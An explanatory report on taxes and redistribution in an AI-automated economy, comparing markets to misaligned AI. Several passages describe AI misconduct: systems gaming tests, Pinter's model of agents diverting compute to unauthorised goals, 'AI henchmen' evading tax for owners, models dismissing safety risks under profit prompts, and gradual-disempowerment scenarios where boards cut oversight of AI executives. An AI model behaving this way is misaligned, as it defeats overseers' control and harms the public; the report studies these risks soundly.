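# Can taxes and redistribution keep an AI-driven economy working for people?

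## How do markets, taxes and transfers serve human welfare?

Redistribution uses taxes and public payments to change who ends up with the income a market economy generates. Governments in rich countries redistribute on a large scale through pensions, unemployment insurance, schooling and health care. They finance most of this from wages, directly through income and payroll taxes and indirectly through taxes on what workers spend. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more of the work, the owners of the machines receive more of the income and workers less. Governments may then need more money to support people without wages while collecting less from wages. Proposed responses include taxes on AI use or exceptional profits, a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement) and universal basic capital (an ownership stake in productive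 assets for everyone). Judging these proposals requires some welfare economics, the study of how well an economy serves the people in it.

### Markets and purchasing power

Firms make what customers will pay for, which depends on both how much customers want something and how much money they have. For example, Ana has an income of $100,000 a year and Ben has $10,000. They have different but equally painful illnesses, and each would pay a tenth of a year's income to be cured, which is $10,000 for Ana and $1,000 for Ben. If each cure costs $2,000 to make, a company can profit by selling Ana hers but won't make Ben's. If their incomes were swapped, the company would make Ben's cure and not Ana's, even though their illnesses would be the same as before. People with more income therefore have more influence over what the economy produces.

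Economists would still call the first outcome Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Ben will pay at most $1,000 towards a $2,000 cure, so somebody else would have to lose $1,000 for him to get it. Pareto efficiency rules out waste, but an outcome can be efficient even if the starting incomes were unfair.

In the early 1950s, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave the modern proofs of two theorems linking markets to efficiency. Under the first welfare theorem, competitive markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome if several demanding conditions hold. Every buyer and seller must be too small to move prices and must know what is on offer. Nobody's actions may harm third parties. A market must also exist for everything people care about, including insurance against future misfortune. Real markets do not meet this last condition.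 Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, point out that workers have very little access to long-term insurance against the risk that technology makes their labour worthless, and they see social insurance as a way to fill the gap.

According to the second welfare theorem, competitive markets can in principle produce any efficient outcome, provided that the government first redistributes wealth suitably and then leaves prices alone. If the government moves $45,000 from Ana to Ben, each has $55,000. Each would now pay up to $5,500 for a cure, so the company makes both without any official telling it to. This theorem adds the condition that, roughly, producing on a large scale brings no great cost advantage. AI fits that condition badly because a leading system is expensive to develop, while serving one more customer costs very little, which favours a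 few large suppliers. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, put the development cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars and rising.

The second theorem suggests letting markets decide how to produce and using transfers to decide who gets what, a division of labour that many people find attractive. For AI, this would mean letting markets determine how far automation goes and compensating the people who lose from it out of the gains. How well that can work depends on which taxes governments can actually levy.

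### The limits of real taxes

The transfer from Ana to Ben had no side effects because it was a lump sum, an amount that neither could change by behaving differently. To set lump sums fairly, a tax authority would have to base them on something like inborn earning ability, which it cannot observe. It can observe earnings, but those also depend on effort and luck. If it taxes earnings, people can reduce their tax by earning less. Suppose an employer would pay $20 for an extra hour of work from someone who values that hour of free time at $15. The work would create $5 of benefit. Under a 30 per cent tax, she would take home $14, so she turns down the work. The $5 benefit is lost, and the government collects no tax on that hour.

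A government can't reliably find out how able people are by asking them. Korinek and Juelfs work out what a planner who wanted to maximise total well-being would do with full knowledge of everyone's productivity. The planner would give more work to more productive people and, as machines produced more, phase out work, starting with people who have low productivity and get little satisfaction from their jobs. In the simplest version of such a plan, everyone receives the same income, so more able people work longer for no extra pay and would do better by passing for less able. James Mirrlees built the modern theory of income taxation on this difficulty in 1971.

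Governments therefore settle for taxes that redistribute at some cost. A simple design combines a flat tax with an equal payment to everyone. With a 30 per cent tax and a $12,000 payment, a person earning $20,000 gains a net $6,000, a person earning $40,000 breaks even, and a person earning $100,000 pays a net $18,000, or 18 per cent of income. The net rate rises with income even though the tax rate is the same for everyone. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) uses a system of this kind in its models of taxation after automation.

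How high the tax should be depends partly on how people respond to it and partly on a value judgement, so economists who agree on every estimate of the response can still disagree about the right tax. They express the value judgement as a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a whole society based on how well off each person is. Suppose that, at the original incomes, $1,000 is taken from Ana for Ben, but 80 per cent of it is lost through reduced work and administration, so Ben receives $200. Under a rule that adds up dollars, the transfer makes society worse off. A utilitarian rule adds up well-being instead, and if well-being follows percentage changes in income, as in the example of the cures, Ben's gain of 2 per cent outweighs Ana's loss of 1 per cent. Under a rule that counts only the well-being of the worst-off person, the transfer is an improvement even if Ben receives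 only one dollar.

Automation changes the facts in this calculation. Korinek and Lockwood write that in today's economy, redistribution reduces efficiency mainly because taxes discourage work. If people earn little from work anyway, society loses less when taxes discourage it, and other drawbacks of taxation, such as evasion, matter more. Korinek and Juelfs also conclude that progress that displaces workers makes more redistribution desirable. Both analyses assume that a well-meaning government is in charge and work out what it should do.

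### Harms, rents and normal returns

In theory, a few taxes avoid the trade-off between equality and efficiency. One group corrects externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on others and are missing from the price the actor faces. The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging for such costs. A Pigouvian tax is a charge on each unit of a harmful activity, equal to the harm that one more unit does to others.

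Suppose a data centre has diesel generators. The first hour of running them each day is worth $1,000 to the operator, the second $800, the third $600, the fourth $400 and the fifth $200. Fuel costs $300 an hour, so the operator runs them for four hours. The smoke does $400 of damage an hour to the neighbours, so each hour costs society $700, which is more than the third and fourth hours are worth. A tax of $400 an hour raises the operator's own cost to $700, so it stops after two hours. Society avoids a net loss of $400 a day, and the government collects $800 a day.

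Putting a figure on the damage raises the same difficulty as the example of Ana and Ben. If officials measure harm by what the neighbours would pay to avoid the smoke, the same cough counts for less in a poor district than in a rich one. A Pigouvian tax set this way supplies the missing price but keeps the bias towards people with money. Officials can give more weight to harm to poorer people, but then they have to choose a social welfare function.

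Taxes on rent also do little damage. The normal return on an investment is the minimum profit that makes it worthwhile, given the risk. Rent is income above what was needed to attract the investment or make the resource available. If an investor would have put $1 million into a project for a 7 per cent return and earns 20 per cent, then $70,000 a year is normal return and $130,000 is rent. The government could take most of the $130,000 and the investor would still go ahead. But a tax on the normal return would leave other projects that promise exactly 7 per cent without backers. Owners of land, radio spectrum or a unique dataset can earn rent because nobody can make more of what they hold.

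Korinek and Lockwood summarise the standard advice for today's economy as taxing rents heavily where feasible and leaving the normal return untaxed. But they acknowledge that Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommended in 2011 that governments tax income from capital, including the normal return.

Telling rents apart from ordinary returns is also hard in practice. In theory a tax on cash flow does it automatically. The company deducts the whole investment at once and later pays tax on everything it brings in. At a rate of 40 per cent, a $100 investment costs the investor $60 and the government $40 in forgone tax. If it pays back $107, the government takes $42.80 and the investor keeps $64.20, still a 7 per cent return on $60, so an ordinary project remains worth doing. But this works only if the government shares losses on the same terms as gains and pays cash to companies that have no profits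 to deduct from. Korinek and Lockwood consider that difficult to implement, and they add that a high return may be a reward for risk. An investor who puts $1 million into each of ten AI start-ups, loses nine of the stakes and gets $11 million back from the tenth has made 10 per cent overall. A tax official who looked only at the tenth company would mistake its return for an enormous rent.

Taxes on harms and taxes on fixed resources such as land do not yet come close to replacing taxes on wages and spending. According to Korinek and Lockwood, they can raise only limited revenue in the current economy.

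### What wages do now

Modern economies distribute income largely through the labour market. Work is the main source of income for people of working age, as Korinek and Juelfs note, and most of them own too little capital to live on. Economists call the part of national income paid for work the labour share, and the rest the capital share. A fall in the labour share need not make workers poorer, because their pay can still rise if the economy grows enough. But it does shift purchasing power, and with it influence over production, towards people who own capital.

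Wages are also the main source of tax revenue in advanced economies, according to Korinek and Lockwood. Taxes on consumption add to this revenue, but workers pay much of those from their wages too. When wage income falls, governments therefore lose revenue just as more of their citizens need support.

Then there is bargaining power. An employer who cannot do without workers has to offer them acceptable pay and conditions, and workers who can afford to refuse a bad job can hold out for better ones. Korinek and Juelfs use the same mechanism to argue for more generous transfers while wages still matter: some recipients work less, labour becomes scarcer, and those who stay in work can demand higher wages and better conditions. (The further claim that governments treat citizens well because they depend on their work is a political one, with evidence of its own.)

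All this depends on labour being scarce, which it has not always been. Korinek divides economic history by which factor of production was scarcest. Before the Industrial Revolution, it was land. Population grew until an additional worker produced barely enough to live on, and wages stayed near subsistence. Industrial technology then made capital easy to accumulate while the number of workers grew slowly, so labour became the scarcest factor, and wages rose along with output, which grew roughly twentyfold.

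In the industrial economy, output depends on technology, capital and labour, *Y = A F(K, L)*. In Korinek's model of the next age, machines can do any human job, and output becomes *Y = A F(K, L + M)*, where *M* stands for AI systems and robots. Because labour and machines are added together, a firm can replace one with the other without loss, and firms can build machines far faster than the human population can grow. The cost of having a machine do a job then sets a ceiling on the human wage for it. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant once that ceiling drops below what a person needs to survive. These results assume that such machines arrive, which Korinek says he takes as given for the sake of the analysis.

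### Three stages of automation

The effects of any policy depend on how far automation has gone, so this report distinguishes three stages. In today's *partly automated economy*, AI does some tasks and most people still live on wages. In a *post-labour economy*, wages would be a negligible share of income, but people would still own the capital and be the consumers. In an *AI-held economy*, AI systems would control most capital and use or reinvest most output without serving human consumption. The two later stages correspond broadly to those Korinek and Lockwood analyse. Both presuppose transformative AI, meaning AI and robots that can do essentially all economically valuable work.

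The difference between a post-labour economy and an AI-held one matters for policy. A post-labour economy still produces for human buyers. Its central problem is that some people may own nearly everything and others nothing, which redistribution among people can in principle solve. In an AI-held economy, much of the output would never reach a human buyer, so taxes on what people earn or spend would miss it.

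Both later stages are hypothetical, and neither follows automatically from better AI. Korinek and Lockwood accept that people may still want some human-made goods and services once machines are extremely capable. Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that customers want a human to do even when a machine would do it better and more cheaply.

### The United States in late 2026

The US labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, fell to 52.7 per cent for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026. That is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous low was 52.8 per cent, one quarter earlier, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. On a broader measure from the Commerce Department, pay and benefits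 fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income generated in the country, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). On that measure, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two percentages have different denominators, so the gap between them does not indicate a further fall.

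Pay has been rising more slowly than output. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4 per cent and hourly pay, after inflation, rose 0.7 per cent, while profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7 per cent. These figures are consistent with AI letting firms produce more without paying workers in proportion, but they are weak evidence that AI is the cause. Korinek and Juelfs cite research from 2014 which found that labour shares were falling in most countries well before the current generation of AI. The labour share is also about half, far from the negligible share that defines a post-labour economy.

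US unemployment shows no sign of mass displacement. The rate was 4 per cent in November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and CBS linked the shortfall to high interest rates and inflation.

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, or 21 per cent, and for 28 per cent of those announced in November alone. These figures come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as relayed by the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the firm's monthly count, put total announced cuts at 692,510, down 41 per cent on the same months of 2025. More than half of that fall came from government, where an exceptional wave of cuts in 2025 had ended. AI's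 share grew partly because the total shrank, but the AI count also rose 160 per cent on a year earlier. The use of AI as a reason for cuts is also spreading beyond technology companies. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, singled out consumer-goods makers and insurers in remarks carried by Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

The 142,393 announced layoffs equal fewer than one in a thousand of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. Some of these cuts will take years. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Employers also choose which reason to give, and a company with weak sales may prefer to cite AI. The count could just as easily be too low, because it leaves out firms that use AI to avoid hiring but lay nobody off.

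## How far is a market economy like a misaligned AI?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers, its users or society intend. Misalignment often begins with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. A developer who wants an AI to write good software may reward it for passing tests, and it may learn to pass them without writing good software. Several writers see a similar fault in market economies, which reward companies for profit whether or not people live better. If the comparison holds, governments could use taxes to correct an economy much as developers correct an AI by changing what they reward.

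### Profit as a proxy

Profit is often a good proxy for welfare. A baker earns it by selling bread that people value at more than it costs to bake, so she feeds the neighbourhood by pursuing her own interest. Profit is a poor proxy when people who need something can't pay for it, as with Ben's cure, when harm falls on others, as with the generator smoke, or when buyers can't easily tell what does them good. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning institutions together with AI, gives subscriptions and engagement (roughly, how much people use a service) as examples of misaligned proxies. It proposes intermediaries that would bargain for thousands of users at once and pay an AI company according to how much its assistant improved those users' lives. The intermediary's measure of improvement would also be a proxy, though perhaps a closer one.

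Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, an essay that treats companies as a kind of AI, suggests that pursuing profit may for a long time have been close to pursuing human welfare, though not identical to it.

In this comparison, a tax changes the reward. The $400 charge on generator smoke made the third hour of running unprofitable, so the operator stopped without being ordered to. Companies and people can also game a tax, as an AI can game a test. In 1696 England began taxing houses partly by their number of windows, a rough sign of the owner's wealth, and some owners bricked up windows to pay less tax, though they were just as rich as before. Legislators, like an AI's developer, are supposed to notice the gaming and revise the reward, but they can be slow to do so. Parliament kept the window tax until 1851.

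### Loyalty to owners and to everyone else

A system can be aligned with one group but not another. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to other people. They call it socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the program infers race from names, addresses and schools and still makes biased choices. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people using his social network. He learns that it is making politics more polarised but leaves it running. The system does exactly what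 Mark wants while harming everyone else, so aligning it more closely with his wishes would not reduce the harm.

Mark's system resembles a well-run company whose managers serve the shareholders faithfully but let its smoke harm the neighbours. Korinek and Balwit recommend economists' usual remedies for such cases. Governments can ban uses of AI that are too harmful to allow and tax those that society wants to reduce but not eliminate.

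Korinek and Balwit accept that some harms are worth their benefits. A company that wins customers with a better AI hurts its rivals, and society accepts this because consumers gain. An AI that puts some people out of work may still be worth having. Weighing such gains and losses would take a complete social welfare function, and Korinek and Balwit doubt that society has one. They cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual preferences, except letting one person dictate, reliably produces a consistent ranking of all the options. They therefore ask only that an AI not act against rankings on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is good. In the economy too, people can see that profit is an imperfect proxy without agreeing on what it should stand for.

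### Growth as an inherited goal

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) belong to the post-growth school, which rejects rising gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal for rich countries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they go beyond an analogy and argue that companies competing for profit and market share will pass the economy's goal of endless growth on to the AI they build. In their view, a superintelligent system trained to pursue growth might then treat people as resources for its own expansion.

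Some evidence suggests that business goals affect how AI systems judge danger. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, So (2026) gave eight language models the role of a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer and had them assess documents containing ambiguous warning signs. In one document, safety incidents had gone from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the reporting threshold. Adding a paragraph that made profitability the primary objective raised the share of answers dismissing the risk by 6.8 percentage points, and the share recommending that the board be told fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to maximise growth raised dismissals by 9.7 points, while an instruction to put safety first made almost no difference.

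This only partly supports O'Neill and colleagues. An instruction to use sound business judgement raised dismissals by 7.2 points, so the effect may not be specific to growth. So's experiment also changed only the prompt, whereas O'Neill and colleagues worry about what models absorb from the economy in which companies train them. All eight models came from companies competing in that economy, yet three, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly responded to the profit objective. Training therefore seems able to counteract much of whatever influence the economy has.

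O'Neill and colleagues' main remedy is satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one to the extreme. They would guide AI with economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which sets a minimum for needs such as health and education and a maximum for pressures such as carbon emissions. They think an AI asked to keep the world between those limits would be less dangerous than one asked to maximise GDP. They are probably right, but satisficing is not a complete safeguard. An AI told to make at least 100 paperclips might keep building factories to be more certain that it had made 100. Somebody also has to decide how much is enough, which raises the disagreement about social welfare again.

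They would also cap the use of resources, for instance the energy that data centres consume. They prefer caps to relying on efficiency because of the rebound effect. If a new chip halves the energy needed for each query and people send three times as many queries, energy use rises by half.

Growth economists have an answer to much of this. GDP adds up the value of what people buy, which can rise because products get better as well as because factories use more material. Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, compared it to finding better recipes instead of just cooking more. Growth also makes redistribution easier. If an economy doubles in size, a 20 per cent tax raises twice as much and leaves the people who pay it with twice as much. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek (2019) calls the alternatives to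 giving markets a large role "not very promising", because prices collect useful information from everyone who buys and sells. But he also points out that the first welfare theorem covers the use of existing resources, not technological progress, so markets may steer innovation in the wrong direction.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that economic activity remains closely linked to energy and materials, and that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. The two sides disagree less about resource caps than it seems, since Korinek lists limits on quantity among economists' standard tools. A cap on energy use also doesn't require settling the argument about growth first, because it will slow growth only a little if output can grow without more energy, and will prevent the growth that does the damage if output can't.

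### Incomplete contracts

Economics can also help us understand AI. A courier company may pay its drivers for each parcel delivered. The contract doesn't mention school playgrounds, but drivers don't take short cuts across them. Economists call such a contract incomplete, because nobody can write rules in advance for every situation. It works anyway because drivers are also guided by law, custom and ordinary decency.

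Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield connected this idea to AI alignment. An AI's reward leaves gaps, as the courier's contract does, but the AI may lack whatever keeps drivers out of the playground. Researchers would therefore have to build systems that fill those gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the point to language models. No developer can write a complete contract with such a model, because it would have to specify the right behaviour for every possible input and output.

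Tax codes are incomplete in the same way. Courts in many countries can disregard a transaction whose only purpose is to save tax, even if it complies with the wording of the law. This gives legislators some protection against gaming they did not foresee, but it works best when taxpayers and their advisers have some idea of what the law was for.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers usually choose a definite objective for an AI in training, but nobody chose one for the economy. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) offers the nearest equivalent. It considers an economy in which machines do all the work and treats purchases as votes on what to produce. The objective is then total consumption, with each good weighted by its market price.

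McAllester draws on a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. Some goods, such as engines sold only to carmakers, have no consumer price because they never reach consumers. Kantorovich showed that a production plan passes a basic test of optimality exactly when there are prices for those goods at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. A central planner and a crowd of competing profit-seekers would therefore be looking for the same plan, so an economy can behave as if it had an objective even when nobody in it holds that objective.

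This objective changes whenever people's tastes or incomes do, and it gives more weight to what rich people want. McAllester remarks that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI could make it possible to allocate goods by need instead of by price. Given the theorem, better computers would not be enough for that, because a planning system that maximised price-weighted consumption would leave Ben without his cure, just as the market did, unless someone changed its objective or Ben's income.

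Consumers also correct companies every day, and few AI systems are corrected in the same way. Korinek notes that the market will supply eggs from humanely kept hens if enough people want them. But shoppers can react only to what they know about, and only if they have money to spend. Their influence would shrink further if automated companies traded mostly with one another, as in the "ascended economy" and "production web" scenarios.

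The most important difference is that companies consist of people. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI safety, points out that even the staff of a tobacco company would balk at a plan to turn everyone into paperclips. An executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of going to prison. A company also faces rivals, governments and a critical public, all of whom think about as fast as its own staff. A superintelligent AI might face none of these restraints.

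These are good reasons not to equate today's companies with a hostile superintelligence. But most of these reasons depend on companies having human staff, and a company that replaces its employees and managers with AI loses the people who might have refused. The analogy is therefore weak for today's partly automated economy but would become stronger as automation advanced.

Legislators' power to change the reward is also a safeguard, but companies can lobby them. AI developers worry that a system might tamper with its own reward, and lobbying for a tax exemption is a legal and familiar version of that. AI could take this further. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers AI agents that help to make and enforce the laws that govern them.

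### What taxes require of AI

Until recently, society governed AI entirely through the people and companies operating it, which Korinek and Balwit call social alignment by extension. This approach succeeds only if operators follow society's rules and their AI systems do what the operators want, and taxes depend on the same two conditions.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law controls corporations largely through their human agents. Directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their own duties, and courts can bar some offenders from running companies. If an operator who wants to evade tax orders an accountant to hide income, the accountant may refuse or go to the authorities. The paper contrasts human agents with an "AI henchman", a loyal system that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its owner.

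Suppose a company owes $1 million in tax and would have to pay $4 million, including a fine, if caught evading it. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, evasion costs $800,000 on average, so a henchman evades. At 30 per cent, the average cost is $1.2 million, so it pays the tax. Henchmen could keep the chance of detection low by moving money through complicated arrangements and erasing their records, and they would not testify against their owners in return for a lighter sentence. Tax authorities can use AI too, so the chance of detection could rise or fall.

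O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to prefer AI "henchmen", which obey illegal orders, if the market offers them. They therefore want the law to require that AI agents in high-stakes roles be designed to refuse such orders. An AI that obeys tax law could still exploit every loophole in it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes obedience to law as a "lower bound" that does not replace regulation.

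The second condition fails if the AI does not pursue its owner's goals. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an AI agent that divides a company's computing capacity *A* between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on tests. It chooses the diverted amount *b* to maximise

*J = m Π(A − b) + f(b)*,

where *Π* is the company's profit, *f* is the test score and *m* is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide disaster. The more capacity AI agents divert, the likelier the disaster becomes.

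Market prices partly restrain the agents. When they divert capacity, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. An extra unit of useful AI work then adds more to profit, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. But diversion also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers *m*. If a disaster would destroy half of output, *m* is 0.95 when its probability is 10 per cent and 0.8 when it is 40 per cent. As *m* falls, useful work counts for less to the agent, while the test score counts for as much as before. The same economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

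In the model, a tax on profits could encourage diversion if the agent's objective included only profit after tax, because useful work would then count for less. The restraint that wages provide would fade as labour became unimportant in production. A charge on AI capacity can help, because each owner ignores the risk that its own AI adds for everyone else. But in Pinter's example with two industries, a small charge in one raises overall human welfare, while a charge in the other lowers it. Pinter took plausible values for the model from the answers of AI systems, so the model is better evidence of which effects are possible than of how large they would be.

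In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for checks that make their AI less likely to divert capacity. If all owners together moved a little spending from extra capacity to these checks, people could be better off without any loss of useful production. A tax on capacity could encourage that shift and help pay for it, but someone would still have to invent checks that work.

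## Could an automated economy stop producing for people?

Companies today make many things that consumers never buy, such as mining trucks and blast furnaces. These products still serve people in the end, because the trucks carry ore for steel, the steel goes into cars, and people buy the cars. Companies also have human owners, who can take the profits and spend them. Several writers have asked whether, once AI ran the companies, production could stop leading to goods for people and profits could stop reaching human owners. The resulting AI-held economy might still grow very fast.

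### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve people's lives, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time to raise profits. A fund run by an algorithm becomes the owner. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. An economy of such companies could build mines, railways and factories without benefiting anyone.

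An economy that doesn't produce for people needs only two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they can keep expanding even if nobody else wants steel or robots.

Alexander doubts that anyone would create such a loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. Later companies sold to those companies, so every chain of orders should lead back to human demand. Ownership should lead back to people too. Companies can own shares in other companies, but people put up the original money, which makes them the "stockholders of last resort". The owners of the steel loop could end it by taking the profits out and spending them.

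A loop could still form by accident. Two pricing algorithms once pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Production could also drift from its original purpose if a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and the nearest consumer, and each slightly misread what the next one wanted. If each layer preserved 99 per cent of that purpose, only 37 per cent would survive all hundred. In real supply chains, a steelworks that receives the wrong ore changes its supplier. Errors build up only where buyers can't detect them or have no other supplier.

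Alexander does not predict an ascended economy. He thinks a superintelligent AI is more likely to transform the world before companies have time to build such an economy.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) gives a reason companies might move in this direction even if nobody wanted to. In his story, technology firms sell a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it run their staff. Companies that hold back fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another faster than people can follow, forming a "production web" that in time needs nothing from outside.

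For years, people benefit from the web because it sells them plenty of cheap goods. Courts that judge monopolies by the effect on consumers therefore find no harm to act on. Company boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too much to shut it down. Its companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

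Critch retells the story with some details changed. In one variant, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, regulators demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract them, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Every variant ends the same way because the pressure to produce more is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Correcting the AI in a single company would therefore achieve little. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure on all companies at once.

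In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues put the worry in more general terms and called it gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the economic part of their argument: AI replaces workers, people lose their roles in economic decisions, and in the end the economy no longer needs them. No AI has to plot against anyone for this to happen. Companies only have to keep choosing the more competitive option, which is increasingly a machine. (Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would lose a reason to look after people too.)

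### How fast would pure accumulators win?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected in the comments on Critch's post. He agreed that competition makes companies produce and reinvest as much as they can, but argued that it does not determine who gets the proceeds. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as fast as one whose AI did not, then pay out the profits when the shareholders asked.

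There remains the danger that owners who spend some of their income lose ground to owners who only accumulate. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. Suppose everyone earns the same return *r*, and one owner saves a fraction *s* of her income. Her wealth grows at the rate *rs*. If the economy as a whole saves a fraction *S*, it grows at the rate *rS*. When the economy has grown *G*-fold, the fraction of her original share that she still holds is

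*G^(s/S − 1)*.

In Christiano's example, one person saves 95 per cent, the average is 99 per cent, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. Her share is multiplied by 10,000 to the power of about −0.04, which is 0.69. She therefore loses 31 per cent of her share, less than Christiano's rough figure of "about half". The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold for her to lose half.

The result depends heavily on how much people save. The table adds two owners who spend more and one who earns a lower return. In every case the rest of the economy saves 99 per cent and earns 20 per cent a year, so 10,000-fold growth takes roughly half a century.

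| Income saved | Yearly return | Part of original share still held | Growth in own wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 105-fold |
| 25% | 20% | 0.1% | 10-fold |
| 95% | 18% | 28% | 2,800-fold |

Christiano put the world's current saving rate at about 25 per cent. People who kept saving at that rate would end up with a thousandth of their original share, so his conclusion requires them to save far more. They could afford to, because in an economy 10,000 times as large, everyone alive could consume a hundred times as much as today and use at most about 1 per cent of the output.

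Even the owner who saves 25 per cent becomes ten times richer, so her shrinking share does her no harm when she buys things that machines can make more of. But if the price of land rose in step with the economy, land would cost 10,000 times as much, and her tenfold fortune would buy a thousandth as much of it as before. Her share therefore matters in the last stage of Critch's story, which depends on things like farmland and clean water. Christiano considered whether keeping the planet habitable might become very expensive relative to output and found no version of this plausible. Governments can also keep land and water off the market.

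Christiano added that taxes already move much more money from high savers to low savers than this effect does. Suppose people own a tenth of all capital and save 95 per cent of what it earns, while accumulators own the rest and save 99 per cent. A tax of 0.4 per cent on the accumulators' income would keep the people's share at a tenth if the proceeds went into people's savings. If people saved only half of their own income, the tax would have to be 4.9 per cent. Low-tax countries might gain on the others, but Christiano thought this would happen even more slowly, and that seizures of property in war would matter far more.

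### What the reply takes for granted

The formula assumes that returns do not fall as capital accumulates, which is reasonable for an economy with transformative AI. In Restrepo's (2025) model, where computers can do all economically valuable work, output eventually rises in proportion to computing power and labour, and the labour share falls towards zero.

The formula also assumes that everyone earns the same return. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander summarises an essay that expects this, because everybody would get about equally good AI investment advice. Even a small difference in returns would matter a lot. An owner who saves 95 per cent of her income but earns an 18 per cent return where others earn 20 keeps 28 per cent of her share. The lower return reduces her share more than spending five times as much of her income as the accumulators do.

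People must also be able to keep what they own. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, points out that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, and is worth something only while the state is willing and able to enforce it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Property has always depended on state enforcement, but people who live on wages can recover from losing their savings. A pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing else, and in a post-labour economy almost everyone would be in her position.

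The AI that manages a person's money must also work for that person. Christiano openly accepted this condition. He thought Critch's story was dangerous exactly to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned.

Finally, she must own some capital at the start. Under the formula, a person who starts with none keeps a share of zero however fast the economy grows. Even if Christiano is right, the many people with little or no capital would depend on transfers or on someone giving them a stake.

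### Slow drift and failed bargains

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the period in which companies and countries hand over control to AI. A board might at first meet its AI chief executive regularly to check that the AI is making the decisions the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back to keep up with its rivals. The AI warns that it will follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may forbid one.

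If regular checks to keep an AI loyal cut a company's return from 20 to 18 per cent, an owner who insists on them keeps 28 per cent of her share instead of 69. The loss would be smaller if the checks cost less.

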